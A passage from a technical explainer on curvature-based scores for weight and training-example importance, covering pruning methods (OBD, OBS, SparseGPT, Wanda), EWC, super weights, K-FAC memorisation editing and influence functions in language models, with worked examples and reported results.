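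| Quantity | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional variances | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 |
| Saliencies, other weight fixed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fisher values | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 4 |
| qᵀH⁻¹q, no damping | 1 | 1 |
| qᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹q, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Squared gradient norm | 2 | 4.25 |

Influence scores have the same form as the last three rows, with g in place of the second q. The gradient norm more than doubles although the function stays the same, which is one reason gradient norms are hard to compare between models.

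H is singular in this example because the loss is flat along the rescaling direction. The undamped score is still well defined, since q has no component in that direction. Without a prior, however, the marginal variance of each weight is infinite. With a prior and a large dataset, the marginal variance of w₁ is about 0.5/τ at (1, 1) and 0.94/τ at (2, 0.5). These variances don't depend on N, so more data of the same kind would not reduce them. The saliency with readjustment is zero at both points, even though deleting either weight would reduce the output to zero. An estimate can therefore be unaffected by rescaling and still be inaccurate.

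Weight decay removes the ambiguity if training reaches a true minimum, because among all the rescaled versions of this network, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. The variance is then well defined, but it depends on the decision to penalise both layers equally. LoRA adapters have the same ambiguity even without a ReLU, because multiplying one thin matrix by a and dividing the other by a leaves their product unchanged. A weight's size divided by its conditional standard deviation is easier to interpret than the variance alone, because rescaling doesn't affect this ratio when the curvature comes only from the data.

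All of these variances also describe only the region around one solution, θ*. Another training run may reach weights that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and a Gaussian around θ* gives those weights almost no probability. Ensembles cover some of these other solutions by training several networks. Sampling near θ* with SGLD doesn't assume a Gaussian, but the samples usually stay near the same solution.

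A single weight's uncertainty is nearly meaningless if it is measured across every solution. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer with 128 units has about 10²¹⁵ equivalent arrangements. If the prior treats the units alike, the weights from a particular input to each of the 128 units have the same distribution under the exact posterior, and therefore the same variance, however differently the trained network uses them.

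## How much each weight matters

Papers use "importance" for at least three quantities. The first is the rise in loss from deleting a weight. The second is sensitivity, the rise in loss from a small change in the weight. The third is usefulness for training, which is how far the loss on a new task would fall if only that weight could change.

The quadratic approximation gives an estimate of each. For a weight with trained value wi, if the other weights stay fixed:

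| Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rise in loss from deletion | ½Hii·wi² |
| Rise in loss from a change of size δ | ½Hii·δ² |
| Fall in a new task's loss from training only this weight | g²/(2h), where g and h are the slope and curvature of the new loss along weight i |

These estimates can rank weights in opposite orders. For example, a weight of 0.01 with curvature 100 is 100 times as sensitive as a weight of 2 with curvature 1, but deleting it raises the loss by only 0.005, while deleting the larger weight raises it by 2. Neither estimate measures how useful a weight would be for a new task, because g and h would have to be recomputed on that task's data.

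### Deleting a weight

Le Cun and colleagues developed Optimal Brain Damage as an alternative to deleting the smallest weights. Deleting only weight i makes δ equal to −wi in position i and zero elsewhere, so the quadratic rise ½δᵀHδ simplifies to ½Hii·wi². Ranking weights by size gives the same order as ranking them by this rise only if every weight has the same curvature.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, by Hassibi and Stork, also changes the remaining weights. It looks for the δ that minimises ½δᵀHδ while keeping δi = −wi. At the solution, the slope must be zero along every weight except i, so Hδ = −μeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Solving for δ gives −μH⁻¹eᵢ, and the condition on δi then gives μ = wi/[H⁻¹]ii. The best change and its effect on the loss are therefore

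δ = −(wi/[H⁻¹]ii) H⁻¹eᵢ, with a rise of wi²/(2[H⁻¹]ii).

For weight 1 of the three-weight network, δ is (−1, 1.9, 0), the compensation described in the first section. Before the next deletion, (H⁻¹eᵢ)(H⁻¹eᵢ)ᵀ/[H⁻¹]ii must also be subtracted from H⁻¹. Deleting weight 1 raises the saliency of weight 2 from 0.049 to 4.2, because no other weight can then compensate for the loss of weight 2. Saliencies can therefore be out of date after one deletion.

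Hassibi and Stork removed 90%, 76% and 62% of the weights from networks trained with weight decay on three small benchmarks, the MONK's problems. In a network trained on the XOR function, their method always deleted the correct weights, while Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weights did not always do so. They also cut a network for pronouncing English text down to 1,560 weights, and it generalised better than an earlier network with 18,000.

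### Protecting weights during later training

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses sensitivity to stop a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. The idea is to use the posterior from the old task as the prior for the new one. If θ₁ is the list of weights after the old task, the Laplace approximation turns that prior into a quadratic penalty around θ₁. Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information, F, gives the training objective

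L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fi(θi − θ₁,i)²,

where L₂ is the loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Here λ is not a damping constant.) Sensitivity is the appropriate measure because the formula already contains the distance that each weight moves. The size of the weight is irrelevant, since nothing pushes it to zero.

The diagonal form still leaves out the coupling between weights. In the three-weight network, lowering weight 1 by 1 and raising weight 2 by 1.9 increases the loss by 0.195, but the diagonal penalty is 3.8. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 4.4, but the penalty is only 2.5. The penalty can therefore block changes that would do little harm and allow more harmful ones.

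Elastic weight consolidation also protects only the abilities covered by the data used to estimate the Fisher information. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) trained the language model Llama3-8B on a series of eight tasks, in three orders. With elastic weight consolidation, the model then solved between 0% and 2.4% of the problems in a programming test. They attribute this to the lack of access to the original training data, without which the penalty has no information about most of the model's abilities.

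The paper's own method trains only the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores on the new task. One version uses the empirical Fisher as the score, and the other divides the average gradient by the square root of the empirical Fisher. The square of the second score is proportional to g²/(2h) if the empirical Fisher is a good estimate of h, so this version ranks weights by their usefulness for training. It kept the programming score between 32% and 35%. Its average score on the eight tasks was between 45 and 49, compared with 33 to 37 for elastic weight consolidation.

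### Pruning and rounding one layer at a time

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of the full Hessian, which is too large to compute for a language model. SparseGPT, GPTQ and Wanda apply the same mathematics to one layer at a time. They run sample text through the model, record the inputs x to a layer, and change the layer's weights in a way meant to keep its outputs close to their original values.

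Let δ be the change to one row of the layer's weight matrix, which holds the weights leading to one output. The squared error over the recorded inputs is

Σ (δᵀx)² = δᵀ(Σ xxᵀ)δ.

This is exactly quadratic, and every row of the layer has the same Hessian, 2Σxxᵀ. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this matrix has 16.8 million entries, far fewer than the full curvature block. In terms of K-FAC, the methods keep the input factor A and replace the output factor S with the identity matrix, so they treat errors of the same size as equally harmful whichever output they occur in.

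SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) uses this Hessian to delete weights and adjust the others. Different rows lose different weights, so each row would normally need its own inverse. SparseGPT instead processes the columns in a fixed order and adjusts only later ones, so all rows can share the same sequence of inverses.

GPTQ applies the same procedure to quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantization changes a weight by a rounding error r, where deletion changes it by −wi. The best adjustment to the other weights is therefore the one above with −wi replaced by r, and the remaining error is r²/(2[H⁻¹]ii). Weights that share a rounding scale have rounding errors of similar size, so a weight's size matters less here than for deletion.

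Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), is simpler. It deletes the weights with the lowest

|wi|·‖xi‖,

where ‖xi‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input i over the sample text. The diagonal of the layer's Hessian is 2‖xi‖², so Optimal Brain Damage would give wi²‖xi‖², the square of Wanda's score. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input with norm 2 scores 2. Deletion by size would remove the wrong one. This matters in language models because a few of their internal features have far larger values than the rest.

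Wanda doesn't use the inverse Hessian or adjust the remaining weights, so it misses redundancy between inputs. If two inputs are always equal, SparseGPT can delete one weight and add its value to the other without changing the output. Wanda's scores for the two weights don't show that this is possible.

### Scores for small steps and the effects of large ones

The output error of a single layer is exactly quadratic, but the model's loss is not, so a quadratic approximation can be inaccurate when deleting a weight is a large step. In the one-weight logistic network from the second section, with every label equal to 1 and w = 5, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 0.083 per example, but the actual rise is 0.69. At w = 10 the actual rise is still 0.69, and the prediction falls to 0.002. The loss is flat around a confident prediction, so a weight on which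 the whole prediction depends can have a score close to zero.

In larger networks, much of the error seems to come from deleting many weights together. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared scores on four small networks with between 55,000 and 546,000 weights. They deleted weights in steps of 10% without retraining and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where 1 would mean that accuracy stayed at its original level until no weights were left.

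| Network and dataset | Weight size | Fisher | √Fisher × size | √Fisher × size, recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer, MNIST digits | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

The Fisher score alone did worse than weight size in three of the four cases and about the same in the fourth. It measures sensitivity to a weight but not the weight's distance to zero. Berman and colleagues derive the product of the two as a distance in a geometry where the Fisher information measures length. The square of this product is proportional to the Optimal Brain Damage saliency with the Fisher in place of the Hessian, so both measures rank weights the same way, and rescaling a ReLU layer changes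 neither.

Recomputing the score after each step helped in every case, and helped the transformers most. Measuring how the Fisher changes as each weight moves to zero made almost no further difference, although it took 3.4 to 4.6 days per transformer instead of about 36 seconds. So in these networks, the large step in any single weight caused little error. The experiments don't include Optimal Brain Surgeon, SparseGPT or Wanda, so they don't support the paper's description of its method as state of the art.

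Importance rankings also change as language models are pruned. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and feed-forward channels from Llama models and rescored the rest. The rank correlation with the original scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after they removed 10%, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. The highest and lowest ranks were the most stable.

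A score can also identify sensitive weights but predict the wrong direction of effect. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by −wi·gi, where wi is the weight and gi is the gradient of the loss on test data. To first order, this is the change in loss from setting the weight to zero. Deleting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, half a millionth of the model, reduced LLaMA3.2-3B's performance to close to zero on most of their tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by weight or gradient alone did much less damage.

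Datta and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring weights and, separately, the lowest-scoring weights. According to the small-step estimate, the first deletion should raise the loss and the second should reduce it. The model collapsed in both cases, so the size of the score was informative, but the estimate was wrong about the direction of the change for the lowest-scoring weights.

Fisher scores do rank importance well in some settings. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied them to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They scored each hidden unit in the experts by averaging the empirical Fisher over all the weights attached to it. Deleting the 12 highest-scoring units out of 1.35 million reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.9% to 0.8%.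 Average accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

The ranking was also useful for choosing what to remove. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the units left this model's average over nine tests at 43.4%, compared with 43.3% before. A second model's average fell from 35.9% to 31.6%. Removing whole experts by Fisher score left the first model with an average of 26.4%, compared with 12% to 16% for scores based on activity, routing or weight size.

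These results may differ from those of Berman and colleagues because He and colleagues score whole units. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's activation times the gradient at the layer's output, and the gradients for its incoming weights depend on the outgoing weights. The combined score therefore includes information about the signal that deleting the unit would remove, while the Fisher value of a single weight does not. Averaging over thousands of weights also reduces noise.

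### Super weights

The most extreme result about deletion comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). Yu, Wang and colleagues found that deleting one weight, which they call a super weight, could reduce a language model's accuracy to the level of guessing and increase its perplexity about a thousandfold, which means that the average loss per token rises by about 6.9. Super weights are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block and produce very large activations, which the researchers use to find them.

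In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 60.6% to 27.0%. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose just as sharply, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, evidently because choosing among four given answers is easier for a damaged model than writing text.

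They then deleted the two largest weights in the corresponding layers of five other models, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the super-weight effect doesn't hold for all language models. But they chose these weights by size and didn't search for large activations, so the experiment shows only that size alone doesn't identify super weights. The five models could still have some elsewhere.

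Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether such important weights would be good ones to train. They trained selected weights on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Trainable weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
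| Random positions in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA adapters in the same layers | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training 100 or 8,192 super weights gave similar results to training 4,096, and so did the experiments on OLMo-7B. Training weights at random positions improved accuracy, so the failure did not come from training few weights or from the choice of layers. However, that comparison used one random seed and only OLMo-1B. The paper is also inconsistent about how it chose which super weights to train. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 must have been chosen by another criterion, probably size.

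Subramanian and colleagues argue that changing super weights in isolation breaks their coordination with the rest of the layer. A simpler possibility is that the steps were too large. The Adam-type optimizer they used moves every weight by roughly the same amount per step, regardless of curvature. The same movement does far more damage where curvature is high, and their analysis suggests it is especially high at super weights. In one of the runs with neighbours, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, which looks like instability. They used one learning rate throughout, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

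Wang, Zhang and Zheng had success training only high-scoring weights, but they chose those weights by their gradients on the new task and used a learning rate ten times lower for Llama3-8B. A weight that is essential to what a network already does is not necessarily a good one to train for a new task.

### Removing directions instead of weights

A function that depends on a combination of weights may be easier to find by scoring directions in weight space than by scoring individual weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) scores directions with K-FAC to try to separate the parts of a model that recite memorised text from the parts it uses more generally.

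Their method edits a weight matrix W as follows:

- Run about 20 million tokens through the model and compute the K-FAC factors A and S, using labels drawn from the model.
- Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of S, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
- Write W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
- Rank the components by their estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
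- Set the other coefficients to zero and add the remaining components back together.

The ranking uses curvature alone, so it measures sensitivity. A deletion score such as Optimal Brain Damage's would multiply the curvature by Cᵢⱼ², the squared size of the component.

Earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example has unusually high curvature. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, whereas many examples share the directions that support general abilities. Memorised text can therefore lie in directions that are relatively flat when the loss is summed over all examples. Suppose that one example out of a million contributes curvature of 100 along its own direction, and that every example contributes 0.01 along a shared one. The totals are 100 and 10,000, so the shared direction has 100 times the curvature.

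K-FAC may exaggerate this difference because its independence assumption can make rarely used directions look flatter than they are. The error might help this method, though it would make an influence estimate less accurate.

They applied the edit to two matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the estimated curvature. They tested it on passages from the training data and on historical quotations, all of which the model had memorised. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, and with an edit that removes a matrix's smallest singular values without using curvature.

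| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit worked much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which neither method was tuned on. But the singular-value edit did almost as well, so the 7B results show little benefit from the curvature estimate itself. The benefit was clearer in a model with one billion weights, where exact recitation of quotations fell to 27.7% with K-FAC and 39.6% with singular values. All the edits also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

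The effect on other abilities varied a lot. The table shows how much of its original score the 7B model kept after the K-FAC edit.

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual recall without a source | 74–86% |
| Maths, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It retained facts that probably appear often in the training data, such as a country's largest city, much better than rarer ones. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original.

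The edit therefore doesn't cleanly separate memorisation from ability. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model memorised its arithmetic or computes it with precise mechanisms that use flat directions. They don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which might return after further training. They chose which layers to edit by testing on memorised passages, so the method still needed some labelled examples.

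A cleaner test used an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### When many weights share a function

Suppose that 100 weights, each equal to 0.01, multiply the same input and that the network adds up the results. If the input is always 1, the output is 1. Suppose the target is also 1 and the loss is half the squared error, summed over N examples. Deleting one weight then raises the loss by 0.00005N. The scores of all 100 weights add up to 0.005N, but deleting them all raises the loss by 0.5N. If the remaining weights can readjust after one is deleted, each individual score is zero, even though the weights together produce the entire output.

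A per-weight ranking doesn't represent redundancy well. If 100 weights are redundant with one another, their scores are equally low, so pruning by score might delete them all at once. Recomputing the scores after small deletions helps because the remaining weights become more important as their number falls. For the same reason, Optimal Brain Surgeon's changes to the remaining weights can compensate for deletions only while enough redundancy is left.

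Fine-tuning with LoRA seems to produce this kind of spread. Subramanian and colleagues identified the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most in OLMo-1B, then trained again with the corresponding parts of the adapter frozen. Accuracy averaged 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing. These positions were evidently replaceable, although the fine-tuning as a whole had improved the model.

Scoring directions solves the problem in the 100-weight example. The direction in which all the weights move together has curvature 100N, and the distance to zero along it is 0.1, so the predicted rise in loss is ½ × 100N × 0.01 = 0.5N, which is exactly right. The exact eigenvectors of H are uncoupled, so the predicted rises from removing several of them add up correctly if the loss is quadratic. K-FAC's eigenvectors are approximate and leave out coupling between layers, so some interactions remain.

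Removing directions doesn't by itself make the stored network smaller. Each direction involves many weights, so Merullo and colleagues' edited matrices still have a number in every position. Shrinking the network still requires removing individual weights or whole units, and therefore dealing with the coupling between them.

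## How much each training example matters

The influence function, qᵀH⁻¹g, is a formula for the effect of removing a training example. It comes from tracking how the minimum of the training loss moves as that example's share of the loss changes.

### Deriving the influence function

Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on one training example, and suppose we add ε copies of that example to the training data, where ε can be fractional or negative. The training loss changes from L(θ) to L(θ) + εℓ(θ), so its minimum θ(ε) depends on ε. Setting ε = 1 duplicates the example, and setting ε = −1 removes it.

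The slope is zero at the minimum, whatever the value of ε:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε gives

(∇²L + ε∇²ℓ) dθ/dε + ∇ℓ = 0.

At ε = 0 the bracket is H and ∇ℓ is the example's gradient g, so

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

The influence function extends this rate of change in a straight line. Adding a copy of the example moves the weights by about −H⁻¹g, and removing the example moves them by about +H⁻¹g. If q is the gradient of the query, the query changes by −qᵀH⁻¹g or +qᵀH⁻¹g. (With the averaged loss, ε is ±1/N.)

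The sign of an influence score varies between papers for two reasons. Some papers describe the effect of adding an example and others the effect of removing it, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues have the opposite sign to Koh and Liang. Papers also differ in whether they measure the change in the loss on a query or in the log-probability of the right answer. Removing a helpful example raises the loss but lowers the log-probability.

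The linear formula is inexact because it ignores the curvature lost when an example is removed. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss is ½Σ(θ − yᵢ)² over ten labels, so the trained weight is the labels' average and H is 10. For a label two units above the average, g is −2, and the formula predicts that removing the label lowers the weight by 0.2. The weight actually falls by 0.222, because only nine labels remain and H drops to 9. This error hardly matters for one example among millions, but if a single example supplies half the curvature in some direction, removing it can move the weights twice as far as predicted.

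The derivation therefore holds only if removing an example is a small change. Training must also have reached a true minimum, since otherwise the first equation is false, and the loss must have positive curvature in every direction, so that H is invertible and there is a single nearby minimum to follow. Large networks usually violate the last two conditions. Even when all three hold, retraining from a random start may end at a different minimum.

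### What the scores estimate in practice

Most implementations replace H with G + λI, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that this replacement changes what the scores estimate. Let θˢ be the final weights, whether or not training reached a minimum. The damped formula approximates the solution of

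θ(ε) = argmin [Σ Dᵢ(θ) + εℓ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²],

which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The last term penalises moving the weights away from θˢ. The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs. If yˢ is the present output on training example i and y is the new one, then

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This is a Bregman divergence, the gap at the new output between the loss and its tangent at the old output. For squared error it is ½(y − yˢ)², so the label drops out and the network's old output becomes the target. For classification, the targets are the probabilities the network already predicts.

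The PBRF for removing an example is the result of raising the loss on that example while keeping the weights and the outputs on the training data close to their current values.

Dᵢ is zero at θˢ and never negative for the usual losses, so θˢ is the minimum at ε = 0. The curvature of ΣDᵢ at θˢ is exactly G. Repeating the derivation gives dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹g without assuming that training converged or that H is invertible. *Steering by Influence* points out that G + λI is therefore the exact matrix for this problem. The only remaining assumption is that the change is small.

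The difference matters when training stops early. Suppose that 100 labels average 1, but training stops with the weight at 0.9. If we remove a label of 3 and train to convergence, the weight rises to 0.98, because finishing the training adds 0.1 and removing the label subtracts only 0.02. The influence formula gives (0.9 − 3)/100 = −0.021, which is close to the effect of removing the label, so in this case it is more useful than the comparison with retraining.

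Bae and colleagues measured the gap between retraining and influence estimates by changing one thing at a time:

- **Warm start:** continue training from θˢ instead of starting again from the original random weights.
- **Proximity:** add the penalty on moving the weights.
- **Non-convergence:** replace the training loss with the Bregman terms.
- **Linearisation:** treat the outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic.
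- **Solver:** solve the resulting equation approximately with LiSSA.

For each network, the experiment removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Network and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
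|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Only the linearisation and solver columns measure errors in computing the PBRF, and those errors are small. The other three columns measure how much the PBRF differs from retraining. On a tenth of the MNIST digits, the predicted changes in test loss had Pearson correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with the changes after retraining from scratch, depending on the network, and between 0.81 and 0.99 with those given by the PBRF. The low correlations are very noisy because they come from only 20 removals, with one retraining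 for each.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right for errors that the network is still fitting. But the PBRF starts from a network that has already learned from the example, and making it unlearn the example is different from never training on it. For instance, an early example might have helped form a feature that thousands of later examples now maintain. Its PBRF would be close to zero even if training without it would have gone differently.

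Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so an estimate can agree more closely with the PBRF without better predicting the effect of retraining. Removing many examples together sharply increased the linearisation error, so a sum of individual scores predicts the effect of deleting a large part of the dataset less reliably.

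### Computing scores for a language model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply the method to language models with 810 million or more weights. They used four models, the largest with 52 billion weights. The largest models in the earlier work they cite were image models with 300 million weights.

Their query is the loss on a completion, such as a chatbot's reply, given its prompt. This loss is minus the completion's log-probability. The computation has four steps:

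1. Fit EK-FAC to the model, once for all queries.
2. Compute the query gradient q with one backward pass.
3. Multiply q by the damped inverse to get v = (G + λI)⁻¹q.
4. For each candidate training sequence, compute the gradient g and take its inner product with v.

Adding a sequence changes the loss on the completion by about −vᵀg, so a sequence with a positive score vᵀg would make the completion more likely. A score of 1 means the log-probability of the whole completion would rise by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely.

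EK-FAC makes the third step fast, so the fourth is the bottleneck. Computing the gradient for a text takes about as much computation as training on it, so scoring the entire pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. A simple implementation would repeat this scoring for every query.

Filtering the corpus first reduces the number of gradients to compute. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, a search method that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and counts rare words more heavily. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed gradients only for those. The filter biases the results because it discards texts that are related to the query in meaning but share few of its words.

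Their other solution, query batching, avoids this bias. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass over the data can serve many queries if all their vectors v fit in memory. Each v is as large as the part of the model under study, so they compressed it. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens. This limit no longer holds after multiplying by the inverse, but a rank-32 approximation still gave nearly the same scores. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 32 takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Grosse and colleagues could then store hundreds of queries at once and scan at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

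They also left out the attention weights and computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC by comparing its scores with the PBRF on small regression and image datasets and on the 810-million-weight model, using 500 training examples per query. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and it took far less computation when there were several queries. Both did better than gradient similarity. This test supports EK-FAC as a way of inverting the curvature matrix, but it doesn't test whether the PBRF predicts the effect of retraining, which they say they leave open.

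### Dividing by the length of the gradient

The score qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g is proportional to the length of g, so a text with an unusually large gradient can rank high for many unrelated queries. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) divided each score by the length of the document's gradient before reading the top documents. They credit Choe and colleagues with finding that this removes some of the noise. Sindlinger and colleagues go further and scale the curvature-corrected gradients to length 1, which turns the score into a cosine similarity.

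Normalising favours short texts. A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and passages on unrelated subjects make that sum longer without adding to the raw score. Suppose a sentence's gradient and v both have length 1 and point in the same direction. The sentence alone scores 1 with or without normalisation. Now put it in a document with 15 other sentences, whose gradients also have length 1 but are at right angles to v and to each other. The raw score is still 1, but the document's gradient has length √16 = 4, so its normalised score is 0.25. Removing either text would have the same estimated effect on the query, yet the normalised ranking puts the short one first.

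Raw scores have the opposite bias, because longer texts usually have larger gradients and so are more likely to score high by accident. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. mostly avoid both problems by using sequences of 512 tokens. Sindlinger et al. score single sentences, which vary in length, so length could bias their rankings.

A normalised score also no longer estimates how much removing the text would change the model's result on the query. It is suitable for finding related texts, but predicting the size of an effect requires the raw score.

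### From shared words to shared themes

The clearest pattern Grosse and colleagues report is that the most influential sequences often shared only a few words with the query in the smallest model, but tended to share the query's subject or method in the largest.

| Query | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problem about selling clips | Legal arguments about clips that secured a lift | Worked solutions to other maths problems |
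| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search written in Java |
| Chatbot's reply warning of a "race to the bottom" | A passage containing the same phrase | A discussion of how to design an AI system's objectives |

In the smallest model, the ten most influential English sequences for two queries had almost no influence when the queries were translated into Korean and Turkish, but their influence grew with model size. For simple facts, such as the usual measure of inflation, even the smallest model's most influential sequences often contained the answer.

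These examples are persuasive, but Grosse and colleagues chose the queries and usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because those often looked irrelevant. The Java program ranked third after this filtering. Many of the completions also came from a chatbot larger than any of the four models. The smallest model would rarely have written such text, so its gradients may have reflected individual surprising words more than the theme.

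"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports few signs of models copying their training data. When the query was a famous quotation, the most influential training sequences always contained it, so the method can detect memorised text. For ordinary chatbot replies, there was no clear case of a copied sentence. Influence was spread unevenly over many sequences. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a sample of eight queries on the largest model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1.

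**Word order** had a surprisingly large effect. Grosse and colleagues tested the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, using the name as the completion. Training sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. Influence fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The same effect appeared in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one training text had an influence of 0.116 in its original order and 0.030 with the languages swapped, compared with 0.020 for its Mandarin half alone.

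They suggest that a transformer processes words it has already read in its lower layers and forms detailed predictions in its upper layers. If so, training on the reversed sentence would change the wrong layers for the query. Influence functions describe only small changes around the final weights, so this result alone couldn't rule out that full training would overcome the problem. Later training experiments by others found that language models often fail to generalise from "A is B" to "B is A", as the influence result had predicted.

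**Layers** can be scored separately, because EK-FAC leaves out coupling between them. The total score is then a sum with one term per layer:

qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g ≈ Σ qₗᵀ(Gₗ + λI)⁻¹gₗ.

In the largest model, influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 sequences for each. It was less even for individual queries, with influence concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for maths, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle third of the layers, the top sequences were usually the most abstractly related to the query. Scoring only the final layer, a common way to save time, would therefore miss much of the influence. Influence can be divided neatly between layers only by ignoring their coupling.

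### Procedures and facts

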